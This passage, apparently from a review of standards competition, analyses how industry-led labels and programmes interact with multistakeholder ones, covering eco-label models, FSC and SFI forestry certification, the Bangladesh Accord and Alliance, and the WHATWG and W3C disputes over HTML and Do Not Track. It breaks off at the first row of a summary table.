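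Companies can also use each other's reputations. Harbaugh and colleagues point out that a respected product can make a label credible for other products, while a disreputable one can discredit it. The founders of a new industry scheme thus have good reason to recruit a few admired brands first. Harbaugh and colleagues suggest that managers support mandatory labelling or invest in making certain labels "focal", so that they stand out.

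Confusion is probably less serious where the buyers are professionals. *But What Does it Mean* (Heyes, Kapur and colleagues, 2018) allows for this difference by modelling consumers who can make an effort to learn what labels mean. A shopper has little reason to read a forestry standard before buying a notepad, but a government or a large retailer buys enough paper to justify the work. The British government, for example, checked PEFC's transparency and found it inadequate.

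### When the certifier needs the client

Lerner and Tirole's model can still hold when a certifier depends on its clients' fees, because users who know that the certifier is lenient can discount its approval. The model has difficulty when a certifier is more lenient in practice than its published rules suggest.

In the example, suppose a certifier publishes a threshold of 0.4 but approves everything above 0.2. The stronger sponsor now passes 80 per cent of the time instead of 60, and the certifier sells more certificates. Users adopt because they expect an average quality of 0.7, but the actual average is 0.6, and they would have refused had they known. If they find out, they may stop trusting the certificate altogether, which would also hurt companies that met the published threshold.

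Fees are the most visible source of this conflict. TriplePundit (2011), a trade news site, warned that manufacturers' payments to eco-label owners could lead to low standards. Credit-rating agencies have the same conflict because bond issuers pay for the ratings, and there is some evidence that agencies have favoured issuers that bring them more business. Companies that have chosen FSC's standard can still choose among auditors, which could lead to the race to the bottom that Earthsight described.

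The conflict can also arise without fees. Reilly and Klerman (2016), in *Forum Selling*, describe American judges who want to hear more cases for reasons such as prestige, re-election or benefits to the local area. Plaintiffs choose the court, so these judges have an incentive to make the law more favourable to plaintiffs. A non-profit standards body may have a similar incentive if its funders or staff measure success by the number of companies that join. Whether this pressure lowers standards also depends on what buyers and campaigners can observe.

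### When companies found their own forum

Lerner and Tirole assume in their basic model that certifiers of every degree of friendliness already exist. In practice there may be only one, and a company that finds it too strict can try to start another. Chiao and colleagues acknowledge that their count of rival bodies is an imperfect measure of this option.

If the only certifier in the earlier example has a threshold of 0.7, the stronger sponsor passes 30 per cent of the time, and the products users adopt have an average quality of 0.85. A group of such sponsors then founds a body with a threshold of 0.4. Their chance of approval doubles, and users still adopt their products because the average quality of 0.7 is just high enough. Users now have more certified products to choose from, but the average quality is lower. The weaker sponsor gains nothing from the new body because its approved products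 would average only 0.6, below the 0.7 that users require. It has to stay with the strict certifier or offer a concession.

The new body works only if users believe that it rejects products below 0.4. If its founders control it, they could approve everything, and average quality would then be 0.5, the same as with no certifier. Chiao and colleagues report a common view that traditional standards bodies, though slow, give a more effective "stamp of approval" than groups dominated by sponsors. Founders can reassure users by hiring independent auditors or giving outsiders seats on the board, but each step reduces the control they wanted.

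Some manufacturers, retailers and other interested parties make environmental claims without independent certification. Czarnezki and colleagues (2015) call these claims self-declared environmental standards and blame their spread for widespread confusion and scepticism among consumers. Buyers who cannot tell these claims from certified ones will trust both less, which also hurts companies that paid for an audit.

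Control also matters after the founding, because a standards body keeps revising its rules. A model of a single decision leaves this out. Once large buyers have written a label into their purchase contracts, switching to another is inconvenient, so the companies that control the label may be able to relax its requirements without losing many customers. Buyers who foresee this will want some assurance at the start that the companies cannot weaken the rules later. FSC can offer such assurance because each of its chambers can veto changes to the rules. Companies that founded their own body to escape such a veto are unlikely to include one in its statutes.

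## Does competition make standards stricter or weaker?

A new industry scheme can certify more companies than the strict scheme it competes with, but it requires less of each. Its effect on the environment depends on where its members come from, because companies that had no certificate do a little more than before when they join, while those that leave the strict scheme can do less.

### Switchers and newcomers

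Suppose 30 of 100 firms follow an NGO standard and each makes improvements worth 10 units, for a total of 300. Industry then introduces a standard worth 4 units per firm. If 15 firms switch to it and 40 newcomers join, the 15 firms still following the NGO standard contribute 150 units and the 55 following the industry standard contribute 220, so the total rises to 370. If 25 firms switch and only 15 newcomers join, the 5 firms still following the NGO standard contribute 50 units and the 40 following the industry standard contribute 160, so the total falls to 210.

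Each switcher costs 6 units, which is the difference between the two standards, and each newcomer adds 4. The industry standard therefore breaks even at 6 ÷ 4, or 1.5 newcomers per switcher. If H is a firm's improvement under the strict standard and L its improvement under the weaker one, then

break-even newcomers per switcher = (H − L) / L

An industry standard worth 8 units would need only one newcomer for every four switchers, while one worth 2 units would need four newcomers for every switcher.

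The NGO may also change its own standard in response. If it cut its requirement from 10 units to 8, the 15 firms that stayed in the first case would contribute 30 fewer units in total, although the cut might persuade other firms to stay.

### How firms sort themselves between two labels

Fischer and Lyon (2014), in *Competing Environmental Labels*, work out how many firms would switch and how many would join. In their model a firm can make any amount of improvement, s, at a cost of θs, and the unit cost θ differs from firm to firm. Buyers pay a price p(s) that rises with the improvement, but ever more slowly. They can't observe the improvement themselves, so no firm bothers with it unless a label exists. Unlike the confused buyers in Harbaugh and colleagues' model, they understand every label perfectly. If there is one label, a firm adopts it when

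p(s) − θs > p(0)

that is, when it earns more with the label than without. Firms with low costs join first, and a stricter standard attracts fewer of them. The NGO chooses its standard to maximise total improvement, while the industry association chooses its own to maximise total profit. Each may offer only one standard.

Under most common assumptions about how costs vary, an NGO with no rival sets a stricter standard than an industry association with no rival. When both labels exist and the industry's is the weaker one, the association sets it lower than it would without a rival. The firms with the lowest costs have joined the NGO's label, so the association can set its standard to suit firms with higher costs. The NGO may lower its standard to win members back, or raise it to get more out of those that remain.

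Fischer and Lyon give a numerical example in which firms' costs are spread evenly between 0.1 and 1.1 and the price is the natural logarithm of 1 + s. The last column below shows each standard multiplied by its share of firms.

| Labels on offer | NGO standard (share of firms) | Industry standard (share of firms) | Average improvement per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| NGO only | 9.00 (15.6%) | none | 1.40 |
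| Industry only | none | 2.16 (43.2%) | 0.94 |
| Both | 9.00 (8.4%) | 1.53 (42.3%) | 1.40 |

The industry label takes almost half of the NGO label's members, and about 35 per cent of all firms adopt a label for the first time. There are therefore 4.9 newcomers for each firm that switches, which is the number needed to offset a switch from a standard of 9 to one of 1.53. Fischer and Lyon prove that the gain and the harm always cancel out when firms' costs are spread evenly, so competition can help or hurt only if costs are spread unevenly.

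In simulations with other cost patterns, competition usually did harm when most firms had similar costs, because both labels competed for the same firms. In one such simulation, where buyers paid a high premium for even small improvements, the NGO's label attracted 80 per cent of firms on its own and 20 per cent after the industry label arrived. Competition also did harm when all but a few firms could improve cheaply, because the NGO label alone would have achieved most of the possible improvement.

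In simulations, adding an industry label to an NGO label helped the environment when a few specialist firms had low costs and all the others had high ones. An NGO alone then has to choose between a strict standard that hardly any firms adopt and a lax one that requires too little of the specialists. A second label can cover the high-cost firms, leaving the NGO free to be strict. In all the simulations, the industry set a lower standard than it would have set alone, and whenever the NGO lowered its standard too, the environment ended up worse off than with the NGO label alone.

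An industry may pass through these stages in turn, starting with specialists, whose methods then spread until most firms can use them cheaply. Fischer and Lyon suggest that competing labels may be useful early on and that consolidation may be better later. The rival labour schemes Fransen describes suggest that labels may not merge when consolidation would be better.

In the model, the industry earns more with both labels than with its own alone, because the NGO's label gives low-cost firms a more profitable option. An industry association that follows this logic would want to attract some of the NGO's members but not to displace the NGO's label. The result depends on the assumption that the price of one label does not depend on the other. If buyers treat the labels as substitutes, as paper buyers may well do, a cheap industry label could also reduce the earnings of the NGO's members.

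### Labels with several tiers

Some labels have grades. LEED, an American rating scheme for green buildings, awards certified, silver, gold and platinum. An NGO whose label had two grades could in principle serve both specialists and ordinary firms, which would seem to leave less room for a rival with a weaker standard.

Fischer and Lyon (2016), in *A Theory of Multi-Tier Ecolabel Competition*, find that tiers make competition worse for the environment. In their second model, firms have either low or high costs, and buyers differ in how much they will pay for quality. When each sponsor offers a single standard, competition can do more for the environment than the NGO alone, but only if the cost gap is wide and high-cost firms outnumber low-cost ones. Competition always does less than the NGO alone when each sponsor can offer two tiers.

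In this model, a firm earns most at exactly half the strictest standard it would accept. An NGO without a rival can push at least one type of firm to its limit. Once the industry offers each of the two types its most profitable tier, no firm will accept anything stricter, so each type delivers half of what it could. Together they deliver no more than the type with the greater potential would deliver at its limit, so competition achieves no more in total than an NGO without a rival could. The NGO still does some good by competing, because the industry alone would lower its bottom tier to protect the profits of the firms in the top one.

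The published version, *A Theory of Multitier Ecolabel Competition* (2019), finds that this result also holds when new producers can enter the market. The 2016 version adds that both sponsors could do better by agreeing on their tiers, since some combinations raise profits without reducing the total improvement.

Li and van 't Veld (2015), in *Green, greener, greenest*, reach different results by assuming that every firm pays the same to make a green product. Firms then do not care which label they carry, and industry sponsors are indifferent to adding tiers or facing rival labels. NGO sponsors add tiers, or compete with other NGOs, only if buyers' tastes are skewed in a particular way. Li and van 't Veld nevertheless conclude that the frequent competition between NGO and industry labels in the same market is no accident. Equal costs seem unlikely in forestry because slopes, soils and tree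 species differ between owners, so Fischer and Lyon's models probably fit it better.

Rivals can also have similar goals. *Social Labeling by Competing NGOs* (Heyes and Martin 2017) models competition between NGOs that label products. When the number of NGOs is fixed, they race to the top, each demanding more of firms, but the entry of new labels pushes standards down. Firms usually end up adopting too many labels, each of which is too strict. *Inefficient NGO labels* (Heyes and Martin 2018) shows that an established NGO may narrow the range of issues its label covers to keep competitors out. A label can therefore become stricter about protecting birds but stop covering wages, and whether it is stricter overall depends on which issues one counts.

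### The forestry rivalry

Forestry is the best-known test of these ideas. *Can non-state governance 'ratchet up' global environmental standards?* (Cashore, Auld and colleagues, 2007) traces forest certification to the 1992 Rio Earth Summit, where governments failed to agree on a binding forest convention. Environmental groups that had wanted a treaty turned to labels instead. The World Wildlife Fund and Greenpeace helped found FSC in 1993, though Greenpeace has since left.

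A year later, the American Forest and Paper Association created the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI) to give its members more flexibility than FSC did. European forest owners created PEFC in 1999. PEFC now endorses national schemes, including SFI, after assessing them against its international requirements. These cover both how a scheme writes its rules and what the rules require in the forest. PEFC's third assessment of SFI (PEFC 2019) covered standards that SFI had adopted in November 2014 and submitted in September 2015, so the outside check came after the rules were final. SFI promotes its own label but also issues PEFC labels in the United States and Canada under certain conditions.

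FSC started with a strict standard, which left room for industry schemes to offer standards that more firms could meet. Fischer and Lyon cite a dilemma that Bernstein and Cashore identified for anyone who starts a label. Only a few firms can meet a strict standard, but one that most firms can meet may change very little. Whichever kind of standard the first label has, a rival can enter with the other.

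Environmental groups attacked SFI from the start. In May 2005 several of them bought a full-page ad in the New York Times that called it "a historic greenwashing effort" and compared it to a fox guarding a henhouse. Fischer and Lyon's models don't include such campaigns, although the 2014 paper lists them as a useful extension. The models therefore omit one reason for an industry to tighten its rules, since a campaign can lower what buyers will pay for its label.

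By about 2012, FSC had certified 143 million hectares worldwide and PEFC, including SFI, had certified 232 million. Together they covered about 13 per cent of the world's productive forests. FSC's global growth later stalled, though its certified area grew in some countries and shrank in others. PEFC's larger area does not show that it displaced FSC, because the switchers include forest owners who would have applied to FSC if PEFC had not existed, and no register shows how many there are.

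FSC's success also varied by region. In *Governing Through Markets* (2004), Cashore, Auld and Newsom compared British Columbia, the United States, Britain, Germany and Sweden, where FSC competed with schemes backed by industry or landowners. They linked support for FSC to how much a region's forest companies depended on foreign buyers, how ownership of its forests and mills was organised, and whether forestry had already been a political issue there. Campaigners can more easily put pressure on an exporter with large customers abroad than on thousands of families who each own a small wood and sell to the local sawmill.

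How much the difference between the labels matters depends on buyers' policies. If a builder accepts any forest certificate, a forest owner will probably choose the cheapest, but can't do so if the builder insists on FSC. A buyer can also set a minimum and check the schemes against it, as the British government did with PEFC. A weaker scheme then has to improve to meet the minimum, but no scheme is given a reason to exceed it.

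Because buyers' policies have this effect, industry tries to influence them. LEED restricts the use of certain plastics and forest products, so a coalition of industry groups attacked it and promoted Green Globes, which Fischer and Lyon describe as a weaker building standard. PROFOR (2013), a forest research programme, reports that pension funds and investment banks also use forest certificates, but it could not say how much the certificates influence where they invest.

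### Did the forest standards ratchet up?

The hope that competition would raise standards appeared earlier in debates about factory labour. Sabel, O'Rourke and Fung argued in 2000 that rival monitoring schemes would raise standards, a process known as ratcheting, if the public could compare the schemes and each one had to keep improving.

Overdevest (2004) compared competing forestry codes and retailers' experience with them to see which strategies spread high standards. In forestry, the evidence that competition makes standards stricter comes mainly from changes in the industry schemes. The Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI) began as a trade association's own programme and later added independent audits and a separate board, both of which its critics had demanded. In *Assembling an experimentalist regime* (2014), Overdevest and Zeitlin accept that overlapping schemes can encourage forum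 shopping but identify ways in which they can also improve one another.

Judge-Lord, Cashore and McDermott (2020), in *Do Private Regulations Ratchet Up?*, looked at the rules themselves. They compared FSC's American standard with SFI's on 48 social and environmental issues from 2008 to 2016, and separated three kinds of stringency that earlier studies had often mixed up:

- Scope is the range of issues that a standard addresses.
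- Prescriptiveness is the share of issues on which it sets mandatory requirements.
- The performance level is how much each requirement demands.

For example, one standard might require owners to have a programme for protecting streams, a second might forbid felling within 10 metres of the water, and a third might forbid it within 30 metres. All three have the same scope on this issue. Only the second and third are prescriptive, because they set a distance, and the third has the higher performance level.

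Judge-Lord and colleagues found that scope had barely changed and was much the same in both programmes. Both had become more prescriptive, but FSC's American standard had done so faster, a pattern they call "upwardly divergent". They could not add up performance levels across issues, since a limit on clearcuts and a rule on wages have no common unit, so they compared most of them in words. Their comparison includes these contrasts as of 2016:

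| Issue | FSC's American standard | SFI |
|---|---|---|
| Indigenous peoples | Free, prior and informed consent on public and private land | A written policy acknowledging a commitment to respect their rights |
| Old-growth forest | Owners normally map it as conservation forest | Support for conservation programmes, with no duty to identify or restore it |
| Turning forest into something else | A ban with narrow exceptions | No specific policy |
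| Public reporting and consultation | Public and private land | Public land only |
| Right to organise | Workers may associate freely, with a way to resolve disputes | Obey the law and provide training on workers' rights |

The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, reached a similar view. It found that the two programmes covered similar issues in harvesting, wildlife, soil and water, but SFI was generally more flexible and FSC had more requirements for practices in the forest.

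The optimistic and sceptical readings can therefore both be right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that SFI had mandatory rules on 10 issues in 2008 and 14 in 2016, while FSC went from 20 to 30. The industry scheme would have ratcheted up, but the two schemes would not have converged, because the gap between them would have widened from 10 issues to 16. Counting only the issues each standard mentions, whether or not it has mandatory rules on them, might show no change.

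Judge-Lord and colleagues think that many of the conflicting findings came from such differences in measurement, although some reflected the biases of the people making the claims. McDermott, Cashore and Kanowski (2009) had already argued in *Setting the Bar*, a comparison of forest policies, that research on broad goals misses the specific settings that determine how foresters have to behave. Studies also disagree because some consider audits and governance and others don't. SFI's new board and independent auditors count as progress in a study of institutions, but a comparison of written requirements leaves them out.

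FSC's new rules were also more likely to impose costs on firms, while many of SFI's may even have benefited them. An industry scheme can pay for things that all its members want but none would fund alone, such as shared research or a better public image. For example, the current SFI standard's 17 objectives include forestry research, training and community outreach, alongside newer concerns such as fire and climate (SFI, 2022). It also has a separate objective on Indigenous peoples' rights, so the 2016 contrasts may no longer hold in full. FSC's new 250-page standard for the United States outside Alaska and Hawaii took effect in April 2026, with an 18-month transition period (FSC, 2026).

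This doesn't prove that competition caused the tightening. Both programmes began to regulate carbon emissions in 2010, but Judge-Lord and colleagues could not tell whether one was copying the other or both were responding to something else, possibly public concern about the climate. Nor does the rise in SFI's requirements contradict Fischer and Lyon's model, although the industry always loosened its standard in their simulations. The model compares an industry standard with and without a rival, whereas the forestry data show how two rivals changed over eight years. SFI might never have existed without FSC, so there is no record of how strict it would have been alone.

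### Whether stricter text meant better forests

Strict written rules change how a forest is managed only if auditors enforce them and the owner was not already doing what they require. A ban on felling near a stream, for example, does not protect the stream if auditors miss violations, and Earthsight's complaints about FSC concern this kind of failure. Judge-Lord and colleagues deliberately left auditing and enforcement out of their comparison. In practice, a flexible standard with careful auditors could require more than a prescriptive one with careless auditors.

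The owner's starting point is harder to account for. Owners who already manage their land well can pass an audit at little cost, so they are likely to apply first. A certified forest may then look better than its neighbour even if certification changed nothing. Fischer and Lyon avoid this problem by assuming that all firms start from the same level and that a standard measures improvement. They acknowledge that many real labels instead set an absolute standard, which some firms may already meet.

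This can reverse the result of the first example, in which 15 firms switched, 40 newcomers joined and the total rose from 300 units to 370. If half of the newcomers had already been doing everything the industry standard required, their certificates would add nothing. The 15 firms still with the NGO would contribute 150 units, the 15 switchers 60 and the other 20 newcomers 80. The total would be 290, so the forests would be worse off than before the industry scheme arrived, even though the scheme would have 55 members and could report rapid growth.

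Researchers have seldom been able to measure such effects. Blackman and Rivera (2010), in *The Evidence Base for Environmental and Socioeconomic Impacts of "Sustainable" Certification*, reviewed what was known about the results of certifying farms and firms. Fischer and Lyon concluded from that research that there was too little evidence to say with confidence how labels perform in different industries. In 2013, twenty years after FSC was founded, PROFOR's review of forest certification still focused on how to measure its environmental effects.

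*National Forest Certification Study* (Sample, Price and colleagues, 2007) evaluated five US national forests against both the FSC and SFI standards. Using the same land for both avoids the problem that different owners choose different labels, but the study tested how well the standards fit a forest, not how certification affects it over time. The Congressional Research Service considered it uncertain how certification would affect national forest management.

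Direct evidence is so scarce that people rely on assumptions. Grabs, Auld and Cashore observe in *Private regulation, public policy, and the perils of adverse ontological selection* that scholars with access to the same evidence about private governance disagree widely about what problems it can solve.

A better test would follow similar forests under FSC, an industry scheme, or neither for several years before and after certification. This would still measure only each certificate's effect on the forests that have it. To judge the effect of competition between the schemes, researchers would also have to estimate which owners in the industry scheme would otherwise have joined FSC, and how strict FSC's rules would have become without a rival.

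## What happens to a multistakeholder process when industry builds its own?

FSC and its industry rivals both still certify forests. In garment safety, web standards and online advertising, one of two competing bodies eventually gave way, though not always the multistakeholder one.

### Two safety programmes for the same factories

On 23 April 2013, large cracks appeared in Rana Plaza, an eight-storey building near Dhaka in Bangladesh. The bank and shops on the lower floors closed the next day. Several thousand garment workers went in anyway, and the building collapsed, killing more than 1,100 people. Shortly before the collapse, auditors had checked two of the building's factories against a private code of conduct.

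*When industrial democracy meets corporate social responsibility* (Donaghey and Reinecke, 2017) compares the two safety programmes set up after the collapse, drawing on 69 interviews with unions, brands, factory owners and others. Labour groups had drafted a safety agreement in 2012, but fewer than the required four companies signed it. After the collapse, two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, pushed brands to sign its successor, the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, in May 2013. Some American companies, led by Gap and Walmart, refused because the Accord was legally binding, and in July they launched the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety.

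| | Accord | Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Brands | More than 200, from 20 countries | 29, all but one North American |
| Who decided | Three brand and three union representatives, with a chair from the International Labour Organization (ILO) | Four brand representatives, outside experts, an independent chair and, until July 2015, the head of the factory owners' association |
| Role of unions | Co-signatories | An advisory labour committee |
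| Binding duties of brands | Fees, two years of steady orders, arbitration | Fees |
| Factories, October 2016 | 1,646 | 770, half of them also in the Accord |
| Remediation rate near the end | 84% (April 2018) | 93% (December 2018) |

Both programmes sent engineers to inspect factories for structural, fire and electrical hazards, published the reports, gave each factory a repair plan and went back to check the repairs. Factory owners had not signed the Accord and had no seat on its committee, so the Accord's power over them came from the brands' orders. If an owner refused to make repairs, every Accord brand had to stop buying from the factory. If a brand broke its own commitments, a union could take it to arbitration, and the courts of the brand's home country could enforce the result. Alliance brands had no comparable duty to the unions.

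### What the two programmes borrowed from each other

Critics kept comparing the Alliance with the Accord, especially in the United States, where students protested against the Alliance's member brands. The Alliance responded by creating its labour committee. Nine months after the Alliance's launch, it added a rule against reprisals at the committee's request. The rule protected workers who refused to enter a building only if they faced "an imminent and serious danger", whereas the Accord protected them if they believed the building was unsafe. A factory that punished workers for raising safety concerns lost all Accord brands as customers, while the Alliance let each brand decide whether to keep buying from the factory.

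The Accord also borrowed from the Alliance. After factory owners complained that it excluded them, the Accord began holding formal meetings with their association twice a year, but it did not offer the association a seat. The two programmes also had a practical reason to cooperate, since owners supplying both groups of brands might otherwise have received different instructions for the same factory. With the ILO's help, the programmes agreed on inspection standards based on Bangladesh's building code, used a common report template and accepted each other's audits in shared factories.

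Donaghey and Reinecke call this "levelling up" and conclude that the Alliance was stronger than it would have been without the Accord. Interviews cannot establish what Walmart and Gap would have done had the Accord not existed, but the order of events supports the claim, since the Alliance added worker representation and protection only after critics pointed out that it lacked them. The levelling up was limited, though, because the Alliance adopted technical standards and advisory bodies but gave unions no vote.

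The industry-led Alliance did some things better than the multistakeholder Accord. When a dangerous factory closed, the Alliance paid workers up to two months' wages from a central fund, often within days. The Accord promised more but insisted that the employer pay and that unions negotiate the payment. Eight factories shut under the Accord. Workers received their full entitlement at one and less than the legal minimum at three, and the other four cases were still open when the study appeared. Even some unionists who had signed the Accord preferred the Alliance's faster payments.

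Its telephone helpline was also easy to use. It took 98,580 calls in a little over two years, compared with 67 formal complaints to the Accord. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because most of the issues callers raised were unrelated to safety, and an Accord complaint could lead to an order against a factory. At one factory in Dhaka, managers forced nine workers to resign after union members reported that the building was overloaded. The Accord ordered the factory to rehire them with back pay or stop supplying Accord brands, and the factory rehired them. At another, the owner refused a similar order and closed the factory.

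### What the remediation rates measure

The Alliance's final rate comes from its last report, cited in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Bangladesh* (2019), and covers the faults found in its affiliated factories. The Accord's rate, from Clean Clothes Campaign's *Five years after Rana Plaza, the need for the Bangladesh Accord persists* (2018), covers the factories in the programme eight months earlier. Each programme counted its own repairs, so the nine-point gap is weak evidence that the Alliance worked better.

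A programme's repair rate also depends on which factories it still counts. Suppose ten factories have 100 faults each, nine of them have fixed 93 and the tenth has fixed 10. The overall rate is just under 85 per cent. If the programme expels the tenth factory, the rate rises to 93 per cent without any further repairs. By September 2016 the Alliance had suspended 97 factories, while the Accord, with twice as many factories, had cut off 41. By the time the Alliance ended, it had expelled 178. Expulsion can be a sign of strict enforcement, but the workers in an expelled factory may still be in danger.

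Anner (2018), in *Binding Power*, credits the Accord with "sweeping change" in building safety and attributes that change to the Accord's binding duties and the power it gave worker representatives. Much of the same change also took place in the Alliance's factories, where brands had few binding duties. The comparison therefore supports the narrower claim that the Accord set the level the Alliance then had to match.

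While both programs ran, the Alliance complemented the Accord. It brought inspections to about 385 factories that the Accord did not cover, while the Accord kept its brands and its unions kept their votes. Walmart and Gap had refused to sign the Accord before the Alliance existed, and they objected to its legal force, which the unions considered essential. They might still have signed eventually if they had had no alternative.

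### What outlived the Accord and the Alliance

The Alliance closed at the end of 2018. Its former members and other brands started Nirapon, a voluntary programme that was to monitor 600 factories, according to the trade site Just Style. In October 2019 a Bangladeshi court banned Nirapon's activities for six months and asked why the programme should not have to join a new national body, as The Business Standard's *High court imposes ban on Nirapon* reported. The Financial Express' *SC upholds HC ban on 'Nirapon' activities* (2019) names a sweater manufacturer as the petitioner.

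That national body was the RMG (ready-made garments) Sustainability Council, or RSC, which had grown out of a campaign against the Accord. The University of Essex's *After the Accord* (2025) reports that the government and the factory owners' association, the BGMEA, began legal proceedings in late 2018 to expel the Accord, arguing that national regulators could do its work. Under a settlement in May 2019, the Accord agreed to hand over its Bangladeshi operations. UNB, a news agency, reported that until the handover the Accord could not expel any factory or escalate a case without the consent of a BGMEA unit inside the Accord's own office.

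The RSC took over in June 2020 with the Accord's staff and infrastructure. Brands and unions each had half the votes under the Accord, so the brands could not outvote the unions. Owners, brands and unions each have a third of the seats on the RSC's board, which gives owners and brands together a two-thirds majority.

Three campaign groups that had signed the Accord as witnesses examined the effects in Clean Clothes Campaign's *Backsliding Toward Disaster?* (2025). The RSC had begun to give factories extra time if they showed "willingness/cooperativeness" or had corrected 90 per cent of the faults from their first inspection, even if the remaining faults included a missing fire alarm. The RSC expelled 24 factories in 2021, 17 in 2022, 12 in 2023 and 5 in the first ten months of 2024.

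Fewer expulsions could also mean that fewer dangerous factories were left, so the export records are stronger evidence. The Accord used to cut off all of an owner's factories if one was expelled. It gave up this power in the 2019 settlement in return for the owners' associations' promise to withdraw an expelled factory's customs papers within four weeks. The associations took more than 13 months on average during the period with complete data. Of 57 factories that the RSC had expelled, at least 44 were still exporting more than 60 days later, 13 of them to brands that had signed the Accord.

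Campaigners who want the owners off the board wrote the memo. The BGMEA replied, in Textile Focus' *BGMEA's observations on the concerns of Accord Witness Signatories about RSC's Functionality*, that the RSC gives all sides equal voice and authority. That describes who takes part but does not address the evidence on exports.

The memo's complaint that five factories in six had had no meaningful boiler inspection is now partly out of date. The RMG Sustainability Council's *Remediation Progress Rate Report* (2026) shows inspections at 1,302 of the 1,387 factories with boilers. Repairs lag behind, with 13 per cent of boiler faults verified as corrected by June 2026. The figure for fire, electrical and structural faults is 81 per cent, but it is not comparable with the Accord's 84 per cent in 2018 because the method has changed.

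The brands' contract with the unions has outlasted the Accord's control of inspections. It continues as the International Accord, which expanded to Pakistan and announced in September 2026 that 300 brands had signed, the most so far (International Accord, 2026). In Bangladesh, though, brands can meet their obligations only through the RSC. The multistakeholder programme therefore still exists but with weaker enforcement, which fits the definition of undermining. The factory owners and the government weakened it, rather than the rival programme that Walmart and Gap founded.

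### How the browser makers took over HTML

The HTML standard tells browser makers how to display web pages and page authors what they can put in them. In the early 2000s the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) planned to move to a stricter language called XHTML. In 2004 the browser makers Mozilla and Opera asked W3C to extend HTML instead, so that pages could work more like programs. W3C's members voted against the idea. Apple, Mozilla and Opera then founded the Web Hypertext Application Technology Working Group (WHATWG). The journalist Catalin Cimpanu, quoted in *Browser Vendors Win War With W3C* (2019), describes WHATWG as a response to W3C's slow pace as well as to XHTML.

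W3C changed course first, deciding in October 2006 to work with WHATWG, whose text was progressing while the new version of XHTML was still incomplete (Pulse 2.0, *W3C And WHATWG Agree To Collaborate On A Single Version Of HTML*, 2019). W3C closed its XHTML group in 2009. The two bodies worked together on what became HTML5 until 2012, when they split the editing and their texts began to diverge.

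They also made decisions differently. W3C had hundreds of member organisations, including companies, universities and some public-interest groups, which reviewed drafts before W3C approved them as "Recommendations". The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, was a member until 2017. Civil society groups thus had formal rights at W3C, but no reserved share of the votes as they have in FSC's chambers. At WHATWG, anyone can publicly propose a change, but an editor decides what goes into the text, and a steering group of browser makers settles disputes.

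In April 2018 W3C planned to approve version 4.1 of the Document Object Model (DOM), the standard for how programs read and change a web page. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla objected. *Browser vendors win war with W3C over HTML and DOM standards* reports that the version did not advance and that browsers did not implement it.

In May 2019, W3C and WHATWG signed an agreement under which WHATWG maintains the HTML and DOM standards as continually updated texts. W3C stopped publishing its own versions (Neowin, *W3C and WHATWG agree on single HTML and DOM specs*), but its members can raise issues, write tests and help settle disagreements. W3C can also put snapshots of WHATWG's text through its own approval process. A W3C (2021) update extended these terms to further standards. W3C now says on its site that WHATWG's text "obsoletes all other previously-published HTML specifications".

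### Did the public lose a safeguard?

There is a good practical case for the new arrangement, because web developers need to know what browsers will do, and a standard that browsers ignore misinforms them. W3C itself explained the agreement by saying that two competing specifications were generally harmful. WHATWG had also become easier to accept. In 2017 it adopted a patent policy, which Microsoft had wanted before joining, and W3C dates the partnership talks to December of that year, after WHATWG had adopted "many shared features" of W3C's way of working. This borrowing made WHATWG acceptable as a replacement for W3C, whereas in garments it had only made the industry programme easier to coexist with.

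But a standard that browsers follow consistently may still serve some users badly. Browser makers might, for example, want a new page element that screen readers for blind people can't interpret. A disability organisation in W3C could once have pressed W3C to withhold its approval. It can still press W3C not to approve a snapshot of WHATWG's text, but that text would remain the standard. To change it, the organisation would have to persuade an editor or the browser makers.

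The dispute over the DOM suggests that the old safeguard was already weak, since W3C could approve a text but could not make browsers implement it. W3C's refusal also would not have stopped four browser makers from adding something they all wanted. The 2019 agreement therefore took away a formal right that had little force left. WHATWG worked better if judged by implementation alone, but to find out whether users lost anything more than that right, researchers would have to compare how often objections about accessibility or privacy succeeded before and after the agreement.

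This is a clear case of displacement, but only for particular standards. Browser makers no longer follow W3C's own texts on HTML or the DOM, though W3C still writes other standards, including the one for page layout and appearance.

### Do Not Track

W3C's attempt to limit online tracking failed at an earlier stage, before it had a standard. Do Not Track is a signal that a browser sends with each page request to tell the site that the user does not want to be tracked. Sending the signal is technically simple, but it was difficult to decide what counts as tracking and what a company must do when it receives the signal.

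The US Federal Trade Commission supported the idea of Do Not Track in 2010. That year the advertising trade associations that formed the Digital Advertising Alliance (DAA) introduced their own scheme that let people click an icon and opt out of targeted advertising by participating companies. The companies could still collect some data about people who had opted out. In 2011 W3C set up a working group to define Do Not Track, with browser makers, advertising companies, privacy groups and academics as participants. It worked by consensus, and its chairs ruled on objections when members could not agree.

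In early 2012 the DAA promised at a White House event to honour a browser signal. Microsoft then announced that its next browser would send Do Not Track by default. Advertisers replied that a default setting did not express a user's choice, and the DAA told its members that they could ignore signals sent by default. Under Microsoft's plan, the signal would have come from everyone with that browser instead of a minority of users, and honouring it would have cost advertisers much more.

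The group came apart in the summer of 2013:

- In July, the chairs rejected the advertising industry's proposal as the basis for the standard.
- At the end of that month Jonathan Mayer, a privacy researcher at Stanford University, resigned because he saw no viable path to consensus.
- In August, Peter Swire, the co-chair who had come in to broker a compromise, left to join President Obama's review of surveillance.
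- In September the DAA withdrew, saying that it no longer believed the group could produce a workable solution and would run a process of its own.

The remaining members finished a technical description of the signal. W3C closed the group in January 2019 because too few companies had adopted the work or planned to. The advertising industry's opt-out scheme was still running.

The industry's departure only partly explains the group's failure. Mayer, who wanted strong limits on tracking, left before the DAA did, so both sides had doubts about the process. A group that needed consensus between companies that earned money from tracking and people who wanted to stop it might have failed even without a rival scheme. But the opt-out scheme made failure less damaging for advertisers, who could leave the group and still point to a choice they offered users. Privacy groups had no such alternative,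 because they could not make advertisers respond to the signal.

The result is closest to displacement, although W3C lost a draft and some participants rather than a standard in use. The industry scheme only had to stay in place while the draft stalled, so it did not need to win over any users.

### Who can put a standard into practice

The table separates the Alliance from the later campaign by Bangladeshi factory owners, because the two had opposite effects on the Accord.

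| Industry effort | Who could carry out the rules | Binding commitments on the multistakeholder side | Position of buyers and governments | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alliance | Owners, under pressure from brands | Brands bound to unions | Buyers split between the two programmes | Complement |
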